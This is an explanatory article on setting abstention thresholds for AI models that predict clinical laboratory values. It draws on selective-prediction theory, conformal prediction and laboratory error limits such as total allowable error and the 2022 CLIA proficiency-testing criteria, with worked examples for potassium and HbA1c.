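# Abstention thresholds for AI models and tolerable error in clinical laboratories

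## What it means for a model to abstain, and who decides how much error is tolerable

In machine learning, a model abstains when it gives no answer on a case because its expected reliability on that case is below a set threshold. If the case then goes to a named person or a second test, the abstention is a deferral. Clinical laboratories, which measure substances in blood and other human samples, have long done both under other names. They hold back results they doubt, and they follow written limits on how far a result may be from the true value. Whether a model's threshold can be based on those limits depends on what they measure, who set them, and why.

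### One potassium result

A nurse draws blood to measure a patient's potassium, which must stay within a narrow range for the heart to keep its rhythm. If the draw is rough, red cells burst (haemolysis) and release their potassium into the tube. Even a perfect analyser would then report a higher level than the patient's blood had.

People or software can stop the result at several points after that. Reception staff can refuse a tube that is clotted or has no name on it. The analyser measures how strongly burst cells have tinted the serum, which gives a haemolysis index, and its software can block the potassium result when the index is too high. Staff also test control material of known content. *Measurement Uncertainty Guide* (Gulati and Becker, 2026), a manual that the College of American Pathologists (CAP) publishes for laboratories it accredits, gives a sample schedule with controls every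 shift or every eight hours. If the controls fail, the laboratory holds patients' results. If a result is outside the range that the method can measure, the test must be repeated on a diluted sample. Finally, either software releases the result under preset rules (autoverification), or a technologist does so after comparing it with the patient's earlier results.

Whether a laboratory releases a potassium result from a haemolysed sample can depend entirely on how much error someone has decided to tolerate. Roche, which makes analysers, lowered the highest haemolysis index at which it approves releasing a potassium result to 20. Ilardo, Lancien and Barthes, in a 2021 study whose abstract Gulati and Becker reprint, judged the same interference against a total-error limit of ±5.6% and found that results complied up to an index of 75. A laboratory would therefore withhold the potassium result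 for a sample with an index of 50 under Roche's limit but report it under the study's.

### The selective predictor

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of a selective predictor as a pair of functions. The prediction function f takes a case x and produces an answer. The selection function g takes the same case and produces 1 (release the answer) or 0 (abstain). In practice, g(x) is 1 if a confidence score exceeds the abstention threshold τ, and 0 otherwise.

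Two quantities describe how such a system behaves:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) × g(x)] / coverage

Here y is the true answer and E is the average over all the cases the system will receive. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model handles ten cases with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.76, 0.70, 0.61 and 0.55, and gets the fifth, eighth and tenth wrong.

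| Threshold | Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.65 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold generally lowers the error rate and leaves fewer answers, but moving from 0.60 to 0.65 discards a right answer, so the error rate among the remaining answers rises. At 0.75, the system still issues a wrong answer for the fifth case, which has a confidence of 0.88. This is a wrong release, an answer that the system issued but should have withheld. At 0.90, the model makes no errors, but it withholds three right answers along with the three wrong ones.

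A laboratory can pick a row in two ways. It can set the highest selective risk it will accept and take the largest coverage that stays within that limit, which suits a laboratory with a written limit on error. With a limit of 15%, the threshold is 0.75. Or it can set the coverage and accept the resulting risk, perhaps because only one technologist works at night and can review a fifth of the cases.

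Ten cases are too few to set a real threshold. A model that was wrong half the time would get four answers in a row right about once in sixteen tries, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% at a threshold fixed beforehand, a laboratory needs 59 answered cases without an error. For 1%, it needs 299. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies a general version of this reasoning to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The user sets a tolerable error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The algorithm then tries many thresholds on a separate set of labelled cases, with a wider safety margin to account for trying so many. Of the thresholds that meet the user's limits, it keeps the one with the most coverage. The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble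 the labelled ones.

The choice of confidence score matters as much as the threshold. In the same experiments, the model first predicted which chemical substructures a molecule contained and then ranked candidate molecules. Uncertainty about the substructures was a poor predictor of whether the correct molecule ranked first, but uncertainty about the ranking was a much better one. A laboratory therefore needs a score that tracks the particular error it wants to limit, because a score that tracks a related difficulty will withhold the wrong cases.

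Some inputs are so unusual that the model's confidence is meaningless. *Assessing Model Applicability*, a tutorial on machine learning with laboratory data, gives the example of a blood panel with a sodium of 83 and a glucose of 1,500 (ordinary values are near 140 and 100), a pattern that appears when a sugar drip contaminates the sample. The tutorial's remedy is to measure how far each panel lies from the training data and to set a cut-off beyond almost all of the training panels. Ruggieri and Pugnana call this novelty rejection and distinguish it from ambiguity rejection, where the case is familiar but falls close to the boundary between two answers; the potassium tube can need either kind.

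Deferral adds another term to the risk, because the technologist who takes the case also makes mistakes. In Ruggieri and Pugnana's version, the total risk is the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the human's loss on the rest. The human's loss can include a penalty for asking, even when the human's answer is right. A model that defers only the cases that it and the technologist would both get wrong lowers its own selective risk without helping the patient.

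### Chow's rule

An engineer may prefer to start from costs. The rule goes back to work that C. K. Chow published in 1970: abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, C the cost of a wrong answer and a the cost of abstaining. Answering costs (1 − p) × C on average, so the model should abstain when

(1 − p) × C > a

*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) sets the penalty for a medical model's error, C, to 1, so the penalty for abstaining, a, is a fraction of it. If a technologist's review carries a tenth of the penalty of a wrong release, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If a review carries at least half the penalty of an error, a model with two possible answers should never abstain, since its more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right.

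The rule depends on the model being calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If only 80% of them are right, the expected loss from each is twice what the model's confidence implies, and the model will answer questions on which it should abstain.

Kompa and colleagues note that a rule based on costs can be converted into one based on a performance target, and back. The conversion is easy to get wrong because the threshold limits the chance of error on each case admitted, while selective risk is the error rate across all of them. At a threshold of 0.75, the least confident case admitted can have up to a 25% chance of error. The seven cases that passed that threshold in the example had an average confidence of 0.90, so if the model is calibrated, about 10% of such answers should be wrong. A regulator who takes a threshold of 0.75 to mean that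 one answer in four may be wrong has therefore misread it. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.95 because the tolerable error rate is 5% makes the same mistake and withholds more answers than the limit requires.

The two kinds of error in a medical test rarely do equal harm. Suppose a model must report potassium as "normal" or "dangerously high". Missing a dangerous level does 50 units of harm, a false alarm does 5, and a repeat test does 1. If q is the probability that the level is dangerous, reporting "normal" does 50q units of harm on average and reporting "high" does 5(1 − q). Reporting "normal" is less harmful than a repeat test only when q is below 0.02, and reporting "high" only when q is above 0.80. The model should therefore report "normal" only when it is more than 98% sure, report "high" only when it is more than 80% sure, and otherwise abstain so that the test is repeated.

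A single confidence threshold of 0.90 would release some results that should be repeated and withhold others that should be released. At q = 0.10, it would release a "normal" with an expected cost of 5, five times the cost of a repeat test. At q = 0.85, it would withhold a "high" with an expected cost of 0.75, which is less than the cost of a repeat. If the repeat test cost more, the range of q in which the model should abstain would narrow. Above about 4.5 units, that range would disappear and the model should always answer.

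The arithmetic is easy once someone has supplied the 50, the 5 and the 1, but Ruggieri and Pugnana note that setting the cost of abstention is not straightforward and depends heavily on context. Laboratory medicine has worked on a similar problem for decades, and it sets limits on error instead of assigning costs.

### Bias, imprecision and total allowable error

A measurement can go wrong through bias or imprecision. Bias is the difference between the average of repeated measurements on a sample and that sample's reference value. For example, a kitchen scale that always reads ten grams heavy is biased. Imprecision is the scatter of repeated measurements around their own average. Laboratories state it as a standard deviation (SD) or as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the SD as a percentage of the average.

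An industrial chemist can repeat a measurement and average most of the scatter away. Clinical laboratories usually measure each patient's sample once, as Westgard and Westgard, in *Total Analytic Error*, point out, so the patient gets the bias and the scatter together. In 1974 James Westgard and two colleagues therefore proposed judging a method by the two combined. The usual one-sided form is

total error = |bias| + 1.65 × SD

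A method passes if its total error stays within the total allowable error (TEa), the largest difference from the true value that a profession or regulator accepts in a single result. Westgard and Westgard give the example of HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels. With a bias of 1.0% and a CV of 1.5%, the total error is 1.0 + 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.5%, well within the 7.0% that CAP allowed in its survey at the time.

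The factor 1.65 assumes that the bias is a fixed, known number and that the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.65 SDs above the average. It also counts only one tail, which is reasonable when a bias pushes nearly all the large errors to one side. A method with no bias, however, would have 5% of its results more than 1.65 SDs above the true value and another 5% more than 1.65 SDs below it. *New edition of CLSI EP46* (Pereira, 2025), about a guideline on setting these limits, gives 1.96 as the factor for 95% across both tails. It also describes a method that does not assume a normal distribution, in which a laboratory measures many patients' samples by both the new method and a better one and takes the range that holds the central 95% of the differences.

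TEa sets only the size of the allowable error. How often results may exceed that limit depends on the multiplier applied to the SD. If a method just meets the limit at 1.65 SDs, one result in twenty will exceed it. Westgard and Westgard record that the multiplier was 2 in the original proposal and 4, 5 or 6 in later ones. At 4 SDs, the HbA1c method's margin, only about three results in 100,000 would exceed the limit. Anyone who wants to derive a target for selective risk from a TEa also needs the multiplier, which tables of limits seldom include.

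Oosterhuis, Bayat and colleagues (2017), in *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory*, list further objections. A small bias with wide scatter can produce the same total error as a large bias with little scatter, although the two have quite different effects on false positives and false negatives. The bias is itself an estimate with its own error. Nobody knows the true value in a patient's sample, so laboratories estimate total error from control and proficiency-testing material, which is not subject to much of what can go wrong with a patient's sample, such as burst cells. Oosterhuis and colleagues still judge the method useful and recommend keeping it alongside calculations of measurement uncertainty, which put a range around each result.

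### Where the limits come from

In November 2014 the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) held a conference in Milan to revise a 1999 ranking of methods for setting limits on error. The resulting agreement, published in *Defining analytical performance specifications* (Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues, 2015), lists three sources for a limit, which it calls models, and ranks the first two above the third.

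The first source for limits on error is the effect of measurement error on patients. A direct study compares what happens to patients when a test is more or less exact. An indirect study adds error to results, often by simulation, and counts how many patients would be misclassified. Of the sources, this one is closest to the costs in Chow's rule. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that it works only where the links from test to decision to outcome are "straightforward and strong", and that the answer varies with the method, the population and the hospital. Oosterhuis and colleagues could name only a few tests that qualified, including HbA1c and cholesterol. A simulation shows how many patients a given error would misclassify, but someone must still make the hardest choice, which is how many misclassified patients to accept.

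Biological variation is the second source. A healthy person's potassium varies from day to day around a personal set point, and the laboratory's imprecision should be small compared with that variation. The common rule limits imprecision to half the within-person variation. Because the squares of independent variations add, this increases the total scatter by about 12%. A looser "minimum" grade of three-quarters increases it by 25%. The approach covers most tests, if there are good data on people in a steady state.

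A widely used formula for tolerable error adds the largest bias that would be acceptable if there were no imprecision to 1.65 times the largest imprecision that would be acceptable if there were no bias. Oosterhuis and colleagues make a strong case that these two conditions exclude each other, so the sum lets through more bad results than either limit was meant to allow.

Yet even this generous sum can be too strict to meet for substances that the body regulates tightly. One laboratory's reported figures for sodium were 0.6% variation within a person, 0.7% between people and 0.58% imprecision in the method. The formula allows a total error of about 0.73%, or 1 mmol/L at a normal level of 140 mmol/L. The laboratory's method has a total error of 0.96% even with no bias.

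The data behind these limits are also a worry. *Analytical Sigma metrics*, a review of quality tools, reports that the main database of limits based on biological variation had grown to cover more than 350 substances by 2014, when the Milan meeting found structural and methodological weaknesses in it. By the time of the review, every limit recalculated from better studies had become smaller. The review warns that some may become too small for any method on the market to meet.

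The third source is the state of the art, meaning either the best performance technically achievable or the level that a certain share of laboratories already reaches. These figures are easy to get, but, as Sandberg and colleagues concede, they may have no connection with what patients need. A model's developer should be wary of them too, because a threshold set to match current practice carries over any faults in that practice.

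The agreement still stands. Mauro Panteghini, EFLM's president at the time of the conference, told EFLM's *EuroLabNews* (2026) that participants at a meeting in Prague in October 2023 had reviewed all three models and seen no need for a new consensus. Panteghini also asked for more outcome studies and better allocation of tests to models.

Revisions since then have concerned vocabulary and how the models are used. Westgard (2024), in *So long, Specifications! Gear up for Goals*, highlighted a proposal from the Prague papers to reserve the word "specification" for requirements that present methods can meet. The guideline Pereira describes separates "goals", which are aspirations, from "limits", which define the minimum acceptable performance. *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications* argues for weighing information from all three models, whichever one a test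 is assigned to.

A developer will find several tolerable errors for a test such as potassium, because the programmes that send test samples to laboratories grade the results by different criteria. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* cites a 2017 survey in which 42% of these programmes used biological variation and 38% used the state of the art. *Model 1b analytical performance specifications*, a report by Horvath, Sandberg and colleagues on a 2025 workshop about indirect outcome studies, still describes different criteria at different providers and a continuing debate about which model suits which test.

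### Four things called "the standard"

Part of the confusion is verbal, because people use "the standard" for at least four separate things.

The legal standard of care is the level of care required of a competent professional in the circumstances. A court applies it after the event to the facts of one patient's case.

In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) and their regulations set the regulatory minimum that a laboratory must meet to stay in operation. According to Westgard and Westgard, CLIA requires a laboratory, for most tests, to verify the manufacturer's figures for precision and bias, run two levels of control material a day, and pass proficiency testing. In proficiency testing, the laboratory analyses samples of unknown content, and an outside body grades the results against acceptance limits.

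The profession's performance goal is a numerical target for how good a test should be, of the kind described in the Milan consensus. It is binding only if a regulator, an accreditor or the laboratory itself adopts it.

Finally, the laboratory director's own policy can set the tolerable error. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires a laboratory to compare its measurement uncertainty with performance specifications and document the comparison, but does not set the numerical limits. Gulati and Becker tell laboratories to set the requirement themselves, and recommend that the medical director approve the resulting confidence levels.

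A laboratory's own error limit can be much looser than the profession's, as it is for potassium in the sample record that Gulati and Becker print. The laboratory's goal is a CV below 10%, and its three control levels, at 5.9%, 6.3% and 6.6%, are all marked as meeting it. *Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty in Clinical Chemistry*, which draws on biological variation, lists 1.96% as the desirable limit for potassium and 2.94% as the minimum standard, so the laboratory is accepting CVs at least twice what that standard allows. The difference could matter for patients. By the record's own calculation, a result of 4.69 mmol/L could stand for anything from 4.08, which is plainly normal, to 5.3, which many doctors would want to recheck.

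Proficiency testing grades a handful of prepared samples two or three times a year, none of them damaged by a rough blood draw. A laboratory can pass every round and still release a potassium result from a badly haemolysed tube. If that result led to harm, a court would ask what a competent laboratory would have done with that tube. US courts generally accept compliance with a regulation as evidence of proper care, but not as conclusive evidence.

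When no method on the market can meet a professional goal, missing that goal does not by itself make a laboratory negligent or mean that it has broken a rule.

A developer who takes a model's abstention threshold from one of these four sources can claim agreement with that source only. For example, a threshold that keeps errors within a proficiency-testing limit supports a claim about the regulatory minimum, but the developer needs separate evidence that the released answers are good enough for patients or would satisfy a court.

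## The US proficiency-testing limits, turned into a rule for abstaining

The limits that US programmes use to grade proficiency tests under CLIA are the easiest written limits on laboratory error to turn into an abstention threshold, because they are public, numerical and the same for every laboratory. But a threshold also needs a number that the regulations do not supply, and the regulator has warned against using the limits as goals for accuracy.

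### How a laboratory passes or fails

CLIA requires every laboratory that performs tests of moderate or high complexity to enrol in an approved proficiency-testing programme. Tests in the simplest category, called waived tests, are exempt. About 36,000 laboratories had to enrol, according to the final rule *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that administers CLIA.

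For most tests, a proficiency-testing programme sends each laboratory five samples three times a year, and staff must test them as they would patients' samples. The programme then compares each result with a target value. The target can come from a reference method, but it is usually the average result of a peer group, meaning laboratories with similar instruments, methods or reagents. Before averaging, the programme discards results more than three SDs from the mean. If the peer group has fewer than ten members, the programme normally uses the average of all participants.

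Peer groups exist because prepared samples can behave differently from fresh blood on some instruments, and a single target would penalise laboratories for a fault in the samples. But a peer average hides any error that all the peers share. If every analyser of one make reads potassium 0.2 mmol/L too high, in both patients' blood and prepared samples, the target will also be 0.2 mmol/L too high and the laboratories will pass.

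A result counts as correct if it lies within the acceptance limit on either side of the target. *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, requires a laboratory to score at least 80% for each substance in each round, or four samples out of five. A lower score is "unsatisfactory". Two unsatisfactory rounds in a row, or two out of three, make the laboratory's performance "unsuccessful". A few tests have a stricter pass mark. For example, a laboratory looking for unexpected antibodies before a blood transfusion must get every sample right.

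Unsuccessful performance can bring sanctions, but under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Condition*, CMS may order training or technical help instead after a first failure, unless patients are in immediate jeopardy, the laboratory cannot show that it has acted on the problem, or it has a poor record. Accreditors can impose other consequences. For example, ACHC's *Mandatory Citations* requires a laboratory that fails a second time to stop the test for six months and pass two further rounds.

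The pass mark is lenient. If 10% of a laboratory's results fall outside the limit, independently of one another, the laboratory will still pass about 92% of rounds, and its chance of failing at least two out of three is about 2%.

### The 2022 rule

CMS published the current limits on 11 July 2022. They took legal effect two years later, and programmes began grading by them on 1 January 2025. The CMS rule added 29 substances to the list of those requiring proficiency testing, removed five, and tightened many of the limits that had applied since the 1990s. The table shows the limits for six common tests, taken from the full list in Westgard's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing*.

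| Test | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | ±0.5 mmol/L | ±0.3 mmol/L |
| Sodium | ±4 mmol/L | ±4 mmol/L |
| Glucose | ±10% or 6 mg/dL | ±8% or 6 mg/dL |
| Creatinine | ±15% or 0.3 mg/dL | ±10% or 0.2 mg/dL |
| Haemoglobin | ±7% | ±4% |
| Haemoglobin A1c | none | ±8% |

Where a test has two limits, the programme applies the more generous one. At a creatinine target of 0.8 mg/dL, for example, 10% of the target is 0.08 mg/dL, so the limit of 0.2 mg/dL applies, which is 25% of the target. A model that predicts creatinine therefore needs a limit that changes with the level it predicts.

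CMS preferred fixed limits to the older limits based on multiples of the SD, partly because a fixed limit stays the same from round to round and can reflect an outside goal for accuracy. It considered studies of patients' outcomes the best basis for such goals but did not have them. For 53 substances it could start from biological variation. It then asked programmes to regrade two years of real results under several candidate limits, aiming for limits that laboratories would miss on 1–2% of samples. The limits CMS proposed were at least as tight as biological variation required for 34 of the 53 substances. For the other 19, current methods could not have met such limits, so CMS proposed looser ones. In the terms of the Milan consensus, CMS started from biological variation but set its proposed limits by the state of the art.

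### From an acceptance limit to a threshold

Take a model that predicts a number, such as a patient's potassium. Let ŷ be the prediction, y the true value and T the TEa, for which the developer borrows the CLIA acceptance limit. The model should answer only if

P(|y − ŷ| ≤ T) ≥ 1 − α

where P is the probability given everything the model knows about that patient, and α is the largest acceptable chance that an answer is wrong by more than T. CLIA supplies T. Someone else has to choose α.

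If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with no bias, 95% of them lie within 1.96 SDs of zero. Writing σ for the SD of the error on this patient, the rule for α = 5% becomes

answer only if σ ≤ T / 1.96

CMS tightened the limit for potassium from 0.5 to 0.3 mmol/L. Under this rule, that lowers the maximum uncertainty (σ) at which a model could still answer from 0.26 to 0.15 mmol/L.

A known bias, b, leaves less of the limit, T, for random error. If the bias is large relative to σ, the condition is close to |b| + 1.65σ ≤ T, which is the formula laboratories use for total error, applied to a single prediction.

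The weak point is σ, because the model has to estimate it. If the errors are actually 50% larger than the model's σ implies, a prediction that barely qualifies has a 19% chance of being outside the limit rather than 5%.

### Prediction intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction replaces the factor of 1.96 with one taken from the model's own record. In the split version, the developer trains the model on one group of patients and keeps back another, the calibration set. The steps for a potassium model are:

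1. For each calibration patient, divide the size of the model's error by the σ that the model gave for that patient. A score of 2 means the error was twice as large as σ.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 199 patients and α = 5%, this is the 190th. Call it q.
3. For a new patient, draw an interval from ŷ − qσ to ŷ + qσ.
4. Answer only if the half-width, qσ, is no more than T.

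Suppose the 190th score is 2.4. A patient with a σ of 0.12 mmol/L gets a half-width of 0.29, just inside the limit of 0.3, so the model answers. A patient with a σ of 0.14 gets 0.34, and the model abstains. The normal version would have released both results because it uses σ without correcting it, even though this model's σ was too small on the calibration set.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of ranking above the 190th calibration score, and the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the errors and however poor the model. (Writers on conformal prediction call this 95% "coverage", which is different from a selective predictor's coverage, the share of cases it answers.)

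Dividing by σ matters for abstention because ranking the raw errors would give every patient an interval of the same width, and the model would have to answer everyone or no one.

*Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* (Shen, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) used another way of varying the width. The model predicted a lower and an upper bound for each blood-pressure reading, and the score was how far the true reading fell outside them, or a negative number if it fell inside. Calibration then moved both bounds outwards or inwards by the same amount. Such an interval may not be centred on the model's best estimate, so a laboratory using one would have to report the midpoint, or check that both ends lie within TEa of the number it reports. The guarantee also does not make intervals narrow. The average error for daytime systolic pressure was about 14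 mmHg, so intervals that covered 95% of readings had to be wide.

### Errors among the answered cases

The conformal guarantee is an average over all patients, including those on whom the model abstains. Suppose the model sees 1,000 patients, its 95% intervals miss the true value for 50 of them, and it answers for 400. If 40 of the 50 misses are among those 400, the miss rate for released answers is 10%, even though the rate over all 1,000 patients is still 5%, as guaranteed. In general, the miss rate among answered cases can be as high as α, the miss rate allowed over all patients, divided by the fraction of cases the model answers. Here that is 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%.

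Abstention can make this imbalance likely. A model answers when its σ is small, which happens both for patients who are easy to predict and for harder patients whose error it underestimates. If it has learned little about people on dialysis but gives them a small σ, the rule will allow those predictions.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, describe the same danger in a proposal for diagnosis in which a person steps in whenever the model's set of possible answers is too large. The small sets are then treated as confident, but the usual guarantee doesn't limit how many of them are wrong. The paper also cites an analysis of drug-discovery data by Jin and Candès, with an intended miss rate of 1%. Among the compounds for which the model's only remaining answer was "active", that answer was wrong more than 30% of the time.

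The developer can fix this by calibrating on the kind of case that the model will answer. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) computes q from the selected cases alone. For the potassium model, the developer fixes a cut-off for σ in advance, removes every calibration patient above it, and ranks the remaining scores. A new patient within the cut-off is then comparable with the patients used to compute q, so the 95% applies to answered cases. Jin and Ren extend the idea to more complicated selection rules, including selection by the width of a preliminary interval. Their method keeps the calibration cases that would have led to the same selection if they had been the new case.

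Recalibrating can undo the original decision to answer. Suppose q rises from 2.4 to 3.0 when the developer keeps only patients with σ up to 0.125. The half-width at that cut-off is then 0.375, which is over the limit, so the developer must lower the cut-off. But a lower cut-off selects a different group of patients, with its own q. A developer can search for a cut-off that works, but should then either confirm it on patients not used in the search or apply a safety margin like the one Jürgens and colleagues used for molecule identification.

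Counting the errors among answered cases may be simpler. In *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019) describe a way to do this for any model that either gives an interval or abstains. They used held-out patients to estimate how often the intervals a model gave contained the true value, with a confidence interval around the estimate. They tried this on predictions of death and length of stay in intensive care. A laboratory could do the same with errors larger than TEa. If 40 of 400 answered patients had such errors, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. Feng and colleagues also suggest repeating the check in groups chosen beforehand, since an average over answered cases can hide a group for whom the model does badly.

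Some error guarantees for selected cases are weaker than they appear. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) aims to limit the expected share of selected intervals that miss the true value. Jin and Ren point out that when there is only one new case, ordinary conformal intervals already meet that target, because an abstention counts as no error. A laboratory that releases results one at a time needs a stronger guarantee that limits the chance of error given that the model has answered.

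Results that arrive in sequence pose another problem if earlier cases influence which later ones the model answers, as when staff raise the threshold after a run of errors. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) showed that a fix proposed for this setting in 2024 does not guarantee the intended rate among selected cases. A fixed cut-off for σ avoids this problem but still depends on future patients resembling the calibration set.

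### Haemoglobin A1c at 6.5%

Haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) is the percentage of a person's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. In 2010, the American Diabetes Association recommended it for diagnosing diabetes because assays had improved, as Genzen recounts in *CAP TODAY*. The diagnostic cut-off is 6.5%.

CMS first proposed an acceptance limit of 10% for A1c. Many commenters wanted 6%, and several wanted 5%. After programmes regraded recent results under four candidate limits, CMS settled on 8%. Accuracy-based proficiency testing uses samples that behave like patients' blood. CAP requires its accredited laboratories to meet 6% if they use this testing, so it now grades those results against both the 6% and 8% limits.

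These limits are relative to the A1c value, which is itself a percentage. At an A1c of 6.5%, the CLIA limit allows an error of 0.08 × 6.5 = 0.52 percentage points, and the CAP limit allows 0.39. Dividing these errors by 1.96 gives the largest SD at which a model may answer at α = 5%, about 0.27 under CLIA and 0.20 under CAP.

The assay may use up part of that allowance. If the model takes a laboratory result as one of its inputs and passes on the error in it, both sources of error reach the patient. When they are independent, their squares add:

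σ(model)² + σ(assay)² ≤ (T / 1.96)²

The A1c method that Westgard and Westgard used as an example had a CV of 1.5% and a bias of 1.0%. At an A1c of 6.5%, those equal an SD of about 0.10 percentage points and a bias of 0.065 percentage points.

| At an A1c of 6.5% | CLIA, ±8% | CAP, ±6% |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed error | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Largest total SD, no bias | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Left for the model after assay scatter | 0.25 | 0.17 |
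| Left after assay scatter and bias | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Other models estimate A1c without any assay result, for example from a video of the face. Developers usually check such a model against an assay, so the disagreement they observe includes the assay's scatter as well as the model's own error. They can fairly subtract that scatter when estimating the model's error against the true value, but the assay's bias is harder to subtract because a model trained on biased results learns to reproduce the bias.

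An answer well within the limit can still put a patient on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose the model predicts 6.4% with an SD of 0.19, which satisfies both the CLIA and the CAP version of the rule. The true value still has a 30% chance of being 6.5% or more, which meets the criterion for diabetes. An error of 0.1 would be enough to change the diagnosis, and the limits allow errors about four or five times that size.

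If doctors will use the answer for diagnosis, the prediction must also be at least 1.65 SDs from the 6.5% cut-off, to give 95% confidence about which side the patient is on. With an SD of 0.19, the model would have to withhold a diagnosis for any prediction between about 6.2% and 6.8%. It could still release the number to a doctor monitoring a patient with known diabetes, because monitoring does not depend on which side of the cut-off the patient is on.

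Patients whose results are withheld would normally have another test, and their risk of misclassification depends on how the laboratory combines the two results. *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (2026) examines policies that repeat a measurement only after certain first results, and warns that they can reduce one kind of misclassification while increasing the other. For example, suppose a laboratory repeats only results of 6.5% or more, calls a patient diabetic only if both results are that high, and has a measurement SD of 0.20. A patient whose true value is 6.4% then has about a 10% chance of a false diagnosis, down from 31% with a single test. But for a patient whose true value is 6.6%, the chance of a missed diagnosis rises from 31% to 52%. These figures assume that the two measurements have independent errors, which would not be true if the model were run again on the same data.

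### The regulator's warning

The rule itself includes CMS's objection to using its limits this way. Two commenters on the draft had noticed laboratories using acceptance limits as goals for quality control and for verifying new methods. CMS agreed that this was wrong. It replied that proficiency testing exists to find laboratories that perform badly and is "not intended, nor suited, to provide goals for analytical accuracy or clinical performance". CMS said those goals should come from clinical needs and from the manufacturer's labelling approved or cleared by the Food and Drug Administration.

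CMS set the limits for A1c and LDL cholesterol without asking how large an error a patient could safely bear, which supports the objection. Part of the 8% limit for A1c allows for errors caused by prepared samples that do not behave like patients' blood, because CMS did not want to fail laboratories for those errors. For LDL cholesterol, commenters asked for the 12% that the National Cholesterol Education Program uses, but CMS kept 20% after looking at how laboratories would score.

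CLIA's limit for sodium, 4 mmol/L, is so wide that a program could pass the abstention rule on healthy people without using any information about them. The figures in the previous section for variation within and between healthy people combine to an SD of roughly 1.3 mmol/L. If healthy people average 140 mmol/L, a program that printed "140" for every one of them would be within the limit more than 99% of the time. But it would be wrong about patients whose illness had moved their sodium more than 4 mmol/L from 140.

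Like any TEa, the limits also set only the allowable size of an error. A developer could use the CLIA rules to defend several values of α, the acceptable frequency, and the choice among them changes the threshold more than the choice between an 8% and a 6% limit does.

| α | Possible source | Largest SD at an A1c of 6.5%, ±8% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The pass mark of four samples in five | 0.41 |
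| 5% | Statistical convention | 0.27 |
| 2% | Upper end of CMS's target miss rate | 0.22 |
| 1% | Lower end of CMS's target miss rate | 0.20 |

The model's abstention threshold is the same under CLIA's looser limit with an α of 1% as under CAP's tighter limit with an α of 5%. A developer's report that a model "meets the CLIA limit" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives α.

The best reply to CMS is to treat the limit as an outer bound. A model should not send a doctor a number so far off that a proficiency-testing programme would mark it wrong if a laboratory reported it. Falling within the limit does not show that a number is accurate enough to send. Where there is a tighter limit based on clinical need, the developer should use that instead.

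If the model's number is to replace a laboratory's, the target miss rate is the most defensible of the four values for α. Laboratories missed the limits on about 1–2% of samples in the data behind the rule, so a model that missed them on 5% of its answers would be a worse source than the laboratory it replaced. The comparison is rough because the laboratories were testing prepared samples and were often graded against their peers' average.

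Laboratory researchers already use the limits in the way that CMS discourages, sometimes with a caveat. *Longitudinal Sigma-Metric Profiling of Two Clinical Chemistry Platforms* used the 2022 limits as its TEa for 25 of 30 substances, but noted that they are regulatory thresholds. The analysers' scores were very high for a minority of substances with wide limits, and the study advises against reading much into those scores. A model's developer likewise shouldn't read much into a high pass rate on sodium.

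### Models that predict laboratory values

No published study appears to have used TEa to decide when a model should abstain from predicting a laboratory value. Studies of such models tend to report average errors and correlations, which do not show how many of the predictions a laboratory could have released.

An average error can still show roughly whether a model meets the limit. If errors are normally distributed and unbiased, the average absolute error is about 0.8 SDs, so a model that answers every case needs an average error below about 41% of TEa to keep 95% of its predictions within the limit. *LabTOP* (2025), a model that predicts test results from hospital records, reports average errors for many tests. Its average error for total calcium is 0.32 mg/dL, which would be low enough for the CLIA limit of 1.0 mg/dL. For potassium in whole blood it is 0.32 mmol/L, but the limit of 0.3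 would require about 0.12. For haemoglobin it is 6.7%, but the limit of 4% would require about 1.6%. The model might still be accurate enough on these two tests for some patients. To find out, its developers would need an uncertainty estimate for each prediction, and would have to count the errors beyond TEa among the predictions with low enough uncertainty to report.

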